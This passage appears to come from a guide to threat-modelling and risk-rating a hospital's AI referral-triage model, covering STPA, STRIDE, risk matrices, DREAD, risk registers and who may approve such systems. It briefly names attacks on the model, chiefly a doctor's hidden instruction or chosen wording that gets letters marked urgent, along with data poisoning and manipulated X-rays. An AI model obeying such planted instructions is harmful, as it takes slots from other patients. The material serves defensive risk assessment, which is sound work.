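Several of these failures involve no broken component. Safety engineers can look for such failures with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts using it treat an accident as a failure of control, so they study who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.

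They begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a patient whose illness gets worse while waiting, and the hazard is an urgent patient with a routine appointment or none. Next they draw the control structure. The nurse commands the booking software, the model advises the nurse, and the hospital's managers set her workload. The analysts then take each command and ask in what four ways it could be unsafe. For the command "confirm routine", the answers might be:

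- **Nobody gives it when it is needed.** The nurse ends her shift with nine letters still open, and those patients are in no queue at all.
- **Somebody gives it when it is unsafe.** The patient has urgent symptoms.
- **It comes too early, too late or out of order.** She confirms the mark before the clerk has scanned page two.
- **It stops too soon or lasts too long.** The patient gets worse and the family doctor writes again, but the software discards the second letter as a duplicate and the routine booking stands.

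The last step is to work out why each of these could happen, including what the person in control believed at the time. The nurse believes the patient is stable because she never sees the second letter. She also hears nothing about what happened to the patients she sorted, so she has little to judge the model by except its own marks.

If the team applies STRIDE to the arrow from the nurse to the booking software, it identifies the threats of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Preventing all three would not stop the second letter from disappearing, because every component did what its designers intended. An STPA of the nurse's commands would probably not reveal an eavesdropper on the line to the provider, so the hospital needs both methods.

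The drawback of STPA is the effort it takes. Jaal and Bahsi judged another safety method, failure mode and effects analysis, to be complex for IT and security staff who are unfamiliar with safety concepts, and the same is probably true of STPA. A hospital with only an afternoon to spare could limit the analysis to the nurse's three commands: urgent, routine and no appointment.

### How well the methods have been tested

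Jaal and Bahsi's study comes closest to the hospital's situation. Their system collects readings from patients' blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen sensors, and a model uses them to support doctors' decisions. Their diagram of the system has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. They found 18 threats in the machine-learning parts. Eight were attacks on the model or its data, and ten were conventional threats such as eavesdropping. They then surveyed four experts from their own professional networks. All four considered the threats relevant, though some wanted more on insiders, human error and the theft of access rights.

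This shows that a team can use STRIDE on such a system, but not how many threats the team missed, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. The study also assumes that the organisation builds its own model. Jaal and Bahsi suggest that bought products may face different threats, including ones from the supply chain and updates, and these are the ones the hospital most needs to know about.

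In STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani first list the data that a project produces at each stage, from requirements to predictions, and ask how each item could fail. They then match the failures to STRIDE. The failures include honest mistakes, such as a sample that does not represent the population. But in the matching step, they recast unrepresentative data as an attack in which a company publishes biased data to sabotage its competitors. A team that follows the method should keep the first list, or the honest mistakes will be lost. Mauri and Damiani illustrated STRIDE-AI on one system, at the energy company, and did not test whether other people could use it.

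*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of these studies with a user test. It presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool in which users draw a system with ready-made symbols and receive suggested threats from published catalogues, including ATLAS. Four experts first produced a threat model of a clinical data platform, with 44 threats. Seven people without security knowledge then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. Two had degrees in data science, three had degrees in software or information systems, and the other two were a pharmacist and a lawyer.

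The experts judged that four of the seven participants found all the relevant threats, including the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify the system's components. Von der Assen and colleagues summarise this more generously, writing that participants "effectively identified all potential threats". Scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged about 62.

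The result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats already contained all 44 of the experts' threats. Participants had to recognise the right answers rather than think of them. The study had no group working without the tool, and users still had to discard the less relevant suggestions themselves. It is reasonable to conclude that a good catalogue helps beginners, and the hospital's booking clerks could probably use one. None of the three studies followed a system into use to see whether the threat model had prevented any harm.

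Shostack also criticised the review questions in Microsoft's 2019 guidance. Three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity. He thought this reflected too much influence from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages, and was surprised to find so little on bias. He was also puzzled by the advice to change how teams view trust boundaries, because it seemed to mean checking where training data comes from.

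Shostack's most useful objection was to an example in the companion catalogue of failures, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image, supposedly without special privileges. He sketched the system and pointed out that the attacker would have to put the altered image back into the clinic's image store, which does require privileges. The hospital can check every attack it takes from a catalogue in the same way, by using its own diagram to find which part of the system the attacker would need access to.

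### When to plan for attacks on the model

Even when an attack is possible, defending against it may not be worth much of the budget. Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations have no immediate need for a robust model, one trained to resist manipulated inputs. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as standard training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

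They reduce the choice to a short formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Leave out the cost of training, and assume that every attack beats the ordinary model and that a mistake costs the same whoever caused it. The two models then break even when

*z* = *A* × *p*

Suppose the hospital's model is 95% accurate and 20 of its 20,000 letters a year contain some manipulation. Then *p* is 0.1% and *z* is 0.095 percentage points, or 19 letters. A robust model that added more than 19 wrong marks a year would do more harm than good. The real limit is probably lower, because a doctor who tricks the model gets one patient an early slot, while an ordinary mistake may leave someone with cancer in the routine queue. For a bank the limit may be higher, because a fraudster's loan is much harder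 to recover than one made in error.

Raff and colleagues also grade the attacks for an average company. They consider manipulated inputs realistic, even from an attacker with little inside knowledge. They consider the extraction of private data solvable, because differential privacy, which adds randomness to a system's results, limits what anyone can learn about one person. They call data poisoning unrealistic, but Marshall and colleagues described it as the greatest security threat in machine learning and told reviewers to assume that it had already happened. They disagree partly because they had different systems in mind, since Marshall and colleagues were worried about models trained on unvetted public data. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that their grades rest largely on their own judgement. They also examined eight cases, most of them from ATLAS, and several were academic demonstrations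 that no criminal had reason to copy.

They do want some organisations to plan for these attacks now: governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose models end up in other people's products. Everyone else should include robustness in their long-term plans, because the model may become the easiest way in as ordinary security improves. They say hospitals are not yet a common target, because criminals focus on ransomware.

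This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it covers the referral model only in part. The formula compares ordinary models with robust ones, so it is of little use against hidden instructions, which an attacker can write in one sentence without knowing anything about the model. The most likely attacker is also a family doctor worried about a patient, whose aim ransomware would not serve, rather than a criminal. The provider, whose model may sort letters for many hospitals, belongs to the group that should plan now. The hospital therefore has no reason to pay for a robust model of its own, but it should ask what the provider has done about each attack in the NIST taxonomy.

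### The hospital's threat list

Once the team has merged the duplicates, eight threats remain. Each entry describes an event and its consequence, because raters would struggle to assess a word such as "bias" or "poisoning" on its own.

| No. | Threat | Attacker? | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A surgery changes its letter template, the model misses the symptoms, and urgent patients join the routine queue | No | Asking what could change in the letters |
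| 2 | The model misses urgent symptoms more often when the patient used an interpreter, so those patients wait longer | No | Splitting the error rate by group |
| 3 | A nurse confirms "no appointment" without reading the letter, and an ill patient gets only written advice | No | STPA |
| 4 | A second letter reports that a patient is worse, but the routine booking stands | No | STPA |
| 5 | A new version of the model sorts this hospital's letters less well, and patients get the wrong marks until somebody notices | Possibly, at the provider | NIST taxonomy and the update arrow |
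| 6 | Chosen wording or a hidden instruction gets a letter marked urgent, and another patient loses the slot | Yes | NIST taxonomy |
| 7 | Patients' letters leak on the way to the provider or from its servers | Usually | STRIDE |
| 8 | Text conversion fails, the model marks blank pages routine, and urgent patients wait | Not necessarily | Asking what happens when one part stops |

The team also records what it left out and why. It left out theft of the model because the provider would bear the loss. It did not list poisoning separately because the hospital would see it only as a worse version of the model, which is threat 5.

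## Rating the threats and deciding what must be fixed before adoption

The hospital has listed eight threats and doesn't have time to deal with all of them before it signs the contract. The team can rate them to decide which to deal with first and which would make the model too dangerous to use until they are fixed.

For each threat, the team has to estimate how badly it would harm one person, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo the harm, how often it is likely to happen, and how long it would go unnoticed. It helps to keep these five estimates separate. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) uses criteria adapted from Britain's National Health Service, in which the top severity grade covers both death and "impacts on a large number of patients". On that scale, a fault that moves 500 routine appointments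 by a week could get the same grade as one that kills somebody.

If a fault continues until somebody stops it, the team can multiply:

people harmed per year = faults per year × people harmed per day × days until somebody stops the fault

The health service's criteria do not include the last factor, which matters a lot for a model that can be wrong without showing an error message.

### What the model gets wrong on an ordinary day

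The model makes mistakes even when nothing is broken, and the team should count these mistakes first. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent letters that the model marks urgent. Specificity is the share of all other letters that it keeps out of the urgent pile. The base rate is the share of letters that are truly urgent.

Suppose the consultants re-read a sample of last year's letters and estimate that 1,000 of the 20,000 were truly urgent, a base rate of 5%. (The earlier example about interpreters assumed 2,000.) The provider's tests give a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%. In a year, the model would then produce these results:

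| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks urgent | 900 | 1,520 | 2,420 |
| Model marks routine or no appointment | 100 | 17,480 | 17,580 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The model misses 100 urgent patients and raises 1,520 false urgents. Only 900 of its 2,420 urgent marks are right, or 37%, which surprises most people who have just read "90%" and "92%". The reason is that letters that aren't urgent outnumber urgent ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more marks than a high success rate among the urgent ones. With *b* for the base rate, the general formula is

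share of urgent marks that are right = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

At a hospital where 10% of letters were urgent, the same model would be right about 56% of the letters it marked urgent. A provider's figure for this share is therefore of little use unless it was measured at the same base rate. The problem is much worse when police search a large database for one face.

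Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. This model is right about 92% of the time, but a model that never marked a letter urgent would be right 95% of the time and would miss all 1,000 urgent patients.

The two kinds of error also affect different people. The hospital would need about ten urgent slots every working day, although only four urgent patients a day write in. The 100 missed patients are spread through 17,580 letters, so a nurse who checks those letters finds one mistake in about 176, or one every two or three days, and it is hard to stay alert for mistakes that rare.

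### Why test accuracy doesn't limit an attacker

Test accuracy is an average over the test letters, which at best resemble those the hospital usually receives. An attacker tries to write letters that the model will get wrong. A family doctor who finds a phrase that gets letters marked urgent can use it for every patient, so a model that is right 99% of the time in tests may be wrong about every letter this doctor sends.

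The formula that Raff and colleagues use for the expected cost of an ordinary model's errors, per decision, makes the same point:

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

*A* and *p* are again the model's accuracy and the share of attacks, while *c*ₙ and *c*ₐ are the costs of an ordinary error and of a successful attack. Accuracy appears only in the first term, so raising it from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the ordinary errors but doesn't change the cost of attacks. The assumption that every attack works is pessimistic. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers who knew everything about a model succeeded 100% of the time, but those with imperfect knowledge succeeded 33% of the time or less. But the doctor can try again, and learns from each appointment letter whether the last attempt worked.

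It is also hard to estimate what somebody who adapts is likely to do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineered systems don't suit opponents who research their options before choosing one. Although their paper is about terrorism, the same problem applies to a worried family doctor, who will look for another phrase if the hospital blocks the first. For threat 6, the team should ask how much effort and risk an attempt would involve for the doctor and what the doctor would gain, and treat any probability as provisional.

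Raff and colleagues recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of predictions to put a probable upper limit on *p*. If the hospital examines 300 random letters and finds no manipulation, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of letters contain any. That could still mean nearly 200 manipulated letters a year, and the checkers can count only the manipulation they recognise.

### Better monitoring or a better model?

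While rating threat 1, the changed letter template, the team thinks of a ninth threat. Many referral letters include blood results, which the surgery's software copies from a regional laboratory's feed. If the laboratory changed its units and test names, doctors could still read the letters, but the model would no longer recognise an alarming result, and its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 60%.

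About 83 urgent letters arrive each month. The model used to miss 8 of them and now misses 33, so it puts about 25 more urgent patients in the wrong pile each month. If somebody finds the fault in three days, a tenth of a month, it misplaces about 2.5 more patients.

Suppose the provider offers a slightly better model, with a sensitivity of 92%, which would catch 20 more urgent patients a year. Monitoring that finds the laboratory fault in three days instead of a month saves 22.5 patients per fault, so with one fault a year it helps slightly more patients than the better model. If the fault would otherwise have lasted six months, monitoring saves almost 150 patients, more than a perfect model could save on ordinary letters. But if a month-long fault occurs only once every five years, monitoring saves an average of 4.5 patients a year, fewer than the better model.

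The comparison therefore depends on how often such faults happen and how long they last. Nearly all health systems have had malfunctions in their decision-support software, and most chief medical informatics officers in a survey reported at least one in the previous year, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. The causes included changed data fields and codes. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* reports that faults that suppress alerts can go undetected for long periods. This evidence covers decision support in general, much of which uses hand-written rules, but a learned model depends on the same data feeds.

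It can be hard to guess which laboratory changes will harm a model. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage, the researchers found no shift in the data. At another hospital, staff began ordering different numbers of two other blood tests, and the model got worse for some groups of patients. Among those with respiratory disease, the chance that it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived fell by 12 percentage points.

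Finding a fault within three days is also hard, because the hospital won't know for months which patients were truly urgent and has to watch for indirect signs. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, recommends tracking the distribution of predicted risks and the statistics of the inputs. Over three working days, this fault would reduce the number of urgent marks only from about 29 to about 25, which could easily be chance. Subasri and colleagues compared recent model outputs with earlier ones, which doesn't require knowing patients' outcomes, and got their best results with 1,000 hospital stays per test. The referral hospital takes more than twelve working days to receive 1,000 letters. Its monthly run of 200 old letters would miss this fault because those letters contain blood results in the old format.

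It would be easier and more effective for the hospital to count, every day, the letters in which its software finds a blood result in the expected format. If the share drops from a third to almost none, somebody can find out the same afternoon. The hospital should also ask the laboratory for notice of changes. It shouldn't assume the provider already does any of this, since *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found few reports of monitoring in actual operation.

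### Risk matrices and DREAD

Many organisations rate threats with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a grade, such as low, medium or high. The team picks a row and a column for the threat and reads off the grade. (Carmakers have a more elaborate method for attacks on vehicles, in the standard ISO/SAE 21434.)

Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions. He examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, because very different risks end up in the same cell. The categories are also no basis for allocating money, since two threats may both be "high" when one costs £500 to fix and the other £500,000. Different people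 can give opposite ratings to the same risk, especially when its consequences are uncertain.

Cox's most serious objection is that a matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Take a two-by-two grid where frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and risk is frequency × severity. A hazard counts as low risk if both are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. Now suppose that worse events are rarer, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with frequency 0.70 and severity 0.05 counts as medium, with a risk of 0.035. Another, with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35, counts as low, but its risk is 0.14, four times as high. When frequency and severity are related this way, every medium hazard is less risky than every low one, so a team that followed the matrix would do worse than one that chose at random.

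Severe events are often rarer, partly because people work hard to prevent them, so Vatanpour and colleagues tested the objection on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The low-risk cells contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, which supports Cox's point about resolution. But the matrix ranked the real infections sensibly, and the researchers got a wrong ranking only when they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the twelve. They advise against abandoning matrices, but would use them to inform decisions rather than determine them. That seems fair for a first meeting, where the hospital could use a matrix to separate the obviously serious threats from the trivial.

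DREAD, which Microsoft developed early in its security work, uses scores instead of a grid. Raters score each threat from 0 to 10 on each of damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *DREAD Threat Modeling* describes a version that adds up the five scores. Some people average them instead and fix every threat above a chosen threshold, such as 6.5.

Shostack objected in *The DREAD Pirates* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that DREAD added numbers without defining their scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation. Nobody can say what separates a 6 from a 7, but if only threats scoring above 6.5 must be fixed, that difference decides whether a threat gets fixed. Scores can also change quickly. Suppose the hospital gives threat 6 a 7 in four categories and a 1 for discoverability, for an average of 5.8. If one doctor then shares a working phrase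 in a group chat, discoverability becomes 10 and the average rises to 7.6, so a threat the hospital had decided to leave alone must now be fixed.

Another drawback of DREAD for decision systems is that exploitability and discoverability make little sense for a threat without an attacker. DREAD also leaves out how much work a repair takes, even though a fault that can be fixed in five minutes hardly needs a score. Microsoft eventually replaced it with a "bug bar", a list that sets out in advance how serious each kind of flaw is and which ones must be fixed.

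### Ranges, expected harm and a ceiling

Instead of a grade, the team can write down a low and a high estimate for each quantity, and where each estimate came from. For the laboratory fault, without the daily check, it might have:

| Estimate | Low | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per year | 0.2 | 2 | The laboratory's record of past changes |
| Extra urgent patients missed per month | 10 | 40 | A trial with altered letters |
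| Months until somebody notices | 0.1 | 6 | A guess |

Multiplying the low estimates gives 0.2 patients a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 480. Neither result is very likely, because all three estimates would have to be extreme at once. Von der Assen and colleagues built a tool that deals with this by simulation. An expert gives a minimum, a maximum and a confidence level for the loss from an event and for the number of events. The tool turns these into probability distributions, draws from both 100,000 times, and plots the chance that losses will exceed any given amount.

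The hospital can do something similar by counting patients instead of money. Suppose it is 90% confident in each range, treats the three as independent, and uses log-normal distributions, which stretch further upwards than downwards. The middle estimate is then about 10 delayed patients a year, with a 90% range of roughly 1 to 110. The expected harm, the average over all possibilities, is about 30 because a few very bad possibilities raise it. Von der Assen and colleagues use "expected loss" for the middle result, so anyone using their tool should ask for the average too.

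The team can also use the table to decide what to work on. The estimate of detection time spans a factor of 60, far more than the others, and is the only one that somebody guessed. If the daily check cuts detection time to between one and seven days, the expected harm falls from about 30 patients a year to about 2.

Delaying ten patients every year causes the same average harm as delaying 1,000 once a century, but the hospital and many of the patients might never recover from the second. The hospital therefore needs a separate limit on the worst outcome, however low the average is. Suppose it decides that no single fault may cause the model to miss more than 25 extra urgent patients. In the worst case, the model stops recognising urgent letters altogether and misses 75 more patients a month than usual, so somebody must be able to stop the model within ten days. The team can calculate this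 deadline without estimating how likely the fault is, which is useful because nobody has good data on events that happen once in decades.

### Responses and the risk register

Once the hospital has rated a threat, it has Shostack's four choices: avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. Breier and colleagues observe that machine-learning specialists almost always reduce the risk, usually by building a more robust model. Microsoft's training, as Shostack described it, put redesign first, then standard controls, then new controls invented for that threat, and acceptance last.

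The hospital could avoid threat 3 by not letting the model mark letters "no appointment" at all. It can reduce threat 9 with the daily check. It can transfer some of the cost of threat 7 by making the provider pay for a leak. It might accept threat 6 for now, if the audit finds little manipulation and the lost slots do no serious harm.

The risk register records all this, with one entry per threat. The entry for threat 9 might look like this:

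| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and consequence | The laboratory changes how it reports blood results, the model misses warning signs, and urgent patients wait |
| Place in the diagram | Boundary 1, surgery to hospital |
| Severity and reversibility | Possible late cancer diagnosis, which nobody can undo |
| Likelihood and numbers | 0.2 to 2 faults a year, 10 to 40 extra patients missed per month, with sources |
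| Time to detection | 3 days to 6 months now, 1 to 7 days if the daily check works |
| Controls and evidence | Daily count of recognised blood results: not yet tested. Monthly run of old letters: no use against this fault |
| Response | Reduce |
| Residual risk | About 30 patients a year now, about 2 if the daily check works |
| Owner | Head of the booking office |
| Condition for launch | The daily check passes its rehearsal |
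| Accepted or refused by | Blank until somebody with the authority signs |
| Next review | In six months, or when the laboratory, the model or the surgeries' software changes |

### Conditions that block the launch

Some threats are serious enough that the hospital shouldn't start until it has dealt with them. "Adequate monitoring must be in place" won't stop anyone, because a project manager with a deadline can call almost anything adequate. Two people who look at the same evidence should agree on whether the hospital has met the condition. For threat 9, it could read:

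> The hospital will not book appointments from the model's marks until the daily check has passed a rehearsal. The head of audit will change the format of the blood results in a test copy of the incoming letters, on a date that the monitoring staff do not know. The staff must detect the change and switch the test system to its fallback within three days. If they do not, nurses will continue to read every letter without the model, and the head of audit will repeat the rehearsal after the repair.

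This states what the hospital may not do, what the test is, who runs it, the pass mark and what happens after a failure. The team should write it before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, if the staff take five days, somebody will argue that five days is good enough.

A condition about sensitivity also needs enough urgent letters. A random sample of 200 old letters would contain about ten urgent ones. If the model caught nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%, so the test would hardly distinguish the working model from the broken one. The hospital should collect 200 letters that consultants agree are urgent and require the model to catch at least 180. If it catches exactly 180, its true sensitivity is plausibly between about 85% and 93%. Even this test couldn't reliably show that a model with 92% sensitivity was better than one with 90%, since the expected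 difference is only four letters.

### How ratings go wrong

A common mistake is to treat a guess as a measurement. Somebody guesses "once every five years" in a meeting, another person copies it into the register without a source, and by the time it reaches a committee it looks like a measured figure. The team can keep the guess as long as they label it as a guess in the register.

Teams also lower their risk ratings because of controls that nobody has tested. The hospital might assume that nurses will catch 80 of the model's 100 missed urgent patients and record a residual risk of 20. Breier and colleagues relay a checklist for testing such assumptions: whether the control exists and functions, whether it works without errors, whether it achieves what the policy intended, and whether people follow the procedure. A nurse's "confirm" button could pass the first two checks and fail the others.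 The hospital could test the nurses by putting 50 old urgent letters, all wrongly marked routine, into a practice list of normal length. If the nurses catch 30, the best estimate of the residual risk is 40 patients, with a plausible range of about 26 to 54. Until the hospital has run this test, the register should show a residual risk of 100 patients.

Ratings tend to be too low when the people who build or buy the system also rate it. They know how it is supposed to work, and a low rating lets them finish. Shostack noticed that people underestimate how easily the flaws in their own product will be found by others. The hospital could ask two people from outside the project, perhaps a referral nurse from another department and an auditor, to rate each threat separately before comparing their ratings. If they disagree widely, the register should keep both figures as a range, because an average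 would hide the disagreement.

Finally, a hospital can accept many small risks one at a time without noticing the total. Twenty independent threats, each with a 5% chance of happening in a year, may all look minor, but the chance that at least one happens is 64%. A matrix can't be used to add up these risks. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard under which no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. Expected harms can be added, so twelve accepted threats that are each expected to delay five urgent patients a year are together expected to delay 60. The register should show this running total, and anyone accepting another threat should see it before signing.

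## Deciding who may approve the system

Somebody must still accept or refuse the residual risk of threat 9, the change in how the laboratory reports blood results, and sign its entry in the register. The head of the booking office owns the threat and could sign today. But the harm would be a late cancer diagnosis, and she can't hire nurses, end the contract or answer for the hospital's clinical mistakes.

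Whoever approves the system needs authority over the harm it could cause, independence from the people who built or chose it, and the power to stop it. Authority over the harm means controlling the money and staff that could prevent it, and having to answer for it afterwards. Independence means the approver's budget and reputation don't depend on the project going ahead. The approver can stop the system only if staff would obey the order and enough nurses would be available to read the letters by hand.

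Few people meet all three requirements. The hospital's data protection officer is independent but can't cancel a clinic's software. The chief executive can cancel anything, but may have promised the board that the model would save money. The medical director is probably the best choice, as long as somebody else led the purchase. If nobody is suitable, the hospital can split the job. A reviewer from outside the project writes an opinion, and the person with authority signs and explains in writing any decision to overrule the reviewer.

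### Canada's four levels

Canada has a detailed rule about who approves what. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must work out a system's impact level, from I to IV, before using it to make or support decisions about people. The level then determines how much review the system needs, what a person must do and who has to approve it. In April 2024, the main requirements were:

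| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Peer review | Human involvement | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | At least one qualified expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one qualified expert | People step in at set points, and a person makes the final decision | Deputy head |
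| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | At least two qualified experts | As for Level III | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior public servant in a department. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. Mabkhout (2026) points out in *Directive* that agencies need the board's approval to fund their operations, so departments have a strong reason to obey the board. Both the board and a deputy head have the authority and the power to stop a system, but the board is outside the department that wants to use the system, while a deputy head may be under pressure to show that the department is saving money.

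Levels I and II had no special approver, but the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme was still responsible for completing the assessment and making sure the system met the directive's other requirements. That official has authority over the programme but little independence from it.

A department must consult peer reviewers and publish either their full review or a plain-language summary, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. The reviewer may also be a contractor that the department chooses and pays. Publication gives reviewers some influence because ignoring a critical review in public is embarrassing, but the department can publish a summary that sounds milder than the review.

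### What changed in 2025

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. One aim was to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II, and that the other two approvers stay the same. It also proposed that people be able to override the system at every level, and that departments be required to record each override.

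Until then, a department could skip the experts if it published the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed ending this option because journal reviewers were unlikely to cover all the technical and ethical questions.

Under the amended directive, as Mabkhout describes it, a person still has to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. Departments must now approve their assessments as well as publish them. Sources differ on who approves a Level II system. The 2024 proposal named the assistant deputy minister, but according to Button's blog post *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, deputy ministers personally authorise Levels II and III. Both are weak evidence of what the government adopted, because one was only a proposal and the other comes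 from a company that sells help with these assessments. A department with a Level II system should check the approval table in the directive now in force.

### How a system drops a level

A department finds the level by filling in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada, the May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, which give a raw score of up to 169, and 41 about safeguards, which give a mitigation score of up to 77. The bands are 0–25% for Level I, 26–50% for Level II, 51–75% for Level III and 76–100% for Level IV.

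Suppose a system has a raw score of 95:

95 / 169 = 56%, which is Level III

If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. In whole points, it needs 62 out of 77. The calculation becomes:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 / 169 = 48%, which is Level II

Under the April 2024 rules, this system no longer needed a person to make the final decision or a deputy head to approve it. With 61 mitigation points, the department would have deducted nothing, so a single point could remove both requirements. The same applies to any system with a raw score from 87 to 99. Systems with raw scores from 129 to 149 drop from Level IV to Level III, so the deputy head approves them instead of the Treasury Board, and one expert is enough.

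The deduction serves a reasonable purpose by encouraging departments to add safeguards early. The threshold is high, and a system with a very high raw score stays at Level IV whatever its safeguards. A system is probably less dangerous if the department has tested its data, set up an appeal process and consulted the people affected.

An impact level is supposed to show how bad a wrong decision could be, but the deduction lowers it for safeguards, most of which only make a wrong decision less likely. Some don't even do that. A department earns mitigation points for protecting personal information, which is worth doing but doesn't help somebody whose application the system has wrongly rejected. It is also odd to drop the requirement for a human decision because other safeguards are good, when that requirement may be one of the most important safeguards. The hospital should choose its approver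 by the level before any deduction, and let the approver consider the safeguards when deciding whether to approve the system.

Another problem is that, with these weights, severe harm alone isn't enough to reach Level III. Questions about data can add 55 points to the raw score, while questions about impact can add 52 and questions about the decision only 8. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision, and zero elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a hospital that borrowed the questionnaire should still set a minimum of Level III for any system whose wrong decisions could kill somebody or do permanent damage.

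The rule that unknown answers get the lowest score can also change the level. If 11 of the system's 95 points are for risks in the supplier's data, and the supplier won't describe the data, the score falls to 84. That is just under 50%, which puts the system at Level II before any deduction for safeguards.

The rule is easier to defend at the start of a project. Departments first complete the assessment when design begins, before many of the answers exist. If they had to assume the worst, almost every project would look dangerous, and some teams might put off the assessment. Departments must repeat it before the system goes live, when they should know more, but a supplier that withheld its data at the start will probably still be withholding it. A simple remedy is to score the system twice, using the lowest and then the highest option for each unknown answer. If the two scores fall into different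 levels, the higher level applies until somebody finds the answers.

Mabkhout notes that the directive doesn't require anyone outside the department to check the score, and that departments had published only 32 assessments, although a federal register listed more than 400 AI systems. Some of those systems were still under study and others don't make or support decisions that the directive covers, so the real gap is smaller, but 32 still seems too low. Mabkhout concludes that the directive has had fairly limited effects so far.

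### How other schemes divide the work

The US government uses one category, "high-impact" AI, instead of four levels. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) applied this term to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Adding safeguards doesn't remove a system from the category. The phrase "principal basis" is more open to dispute than the Canadian rule, which covers even a system that only gives an official a score or a summary.

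M-25-21 required large agencies to set up AI governance boards led by an official at deputy-secretary level. For high-impact AI, agencies had to follow minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The assessment had to include the signature of whoever accepted the risk and a review by someone who hadn't worked on the system. An agency that couldn't comply had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The officer could waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and had to give reasons in writing.

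The waiver is sensible because a rule written for hundreds of agencies will sometimes be wrong for one of them. But the chief AI officer, who grants waivers, also has the job of promoting the use of AI, and so has a reason to be generous with them.

The Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020, is a general way to divide responsibility for risk. The people who provide a service manage its day-to-day risks. Specialists in risk and compliance advise them and challenge their judgement. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the governing body, such as a hospital's board. Under this division, the hospital's head of audit can run the rehearsal of the daily check but shouldn't approve the referral model, because she would later have to audit her own decision.

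Banks have dealt with unreliable models for much longer than hospitals have. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with a reason to look for faults, enough knowledge to find them and enough influence to get the model changed. The supervisors also wanted banks to review each model at least once a year. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority added in its statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, that a named senior manager should be responsible for managing a bank's model risk. Hospitals are free to copy these ideas, but banks need to check which version their supervisor applies today.

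In 2022, the Finnish researchers Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues proposed the hourglass model of AI governance. Outside demands, such as laws and public pressure, are at the top. In the middle, the organisation turns these into its own strategy and values, and at the bottom it applies them to each AI system throughout the system's life. The model is useful for checking that a legal duty has reached the people who run the software, but it doesn't specify who may approve a high-risk system, which the hospital has to decide.

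### A ladder of approval

The following ladder combines these schemes, but no law or standard prescribes it in this form. Matching the approver's seniority to the harm comes from Canada, the separate roles from the Three Lines Model, and the power to challenge from the banks.

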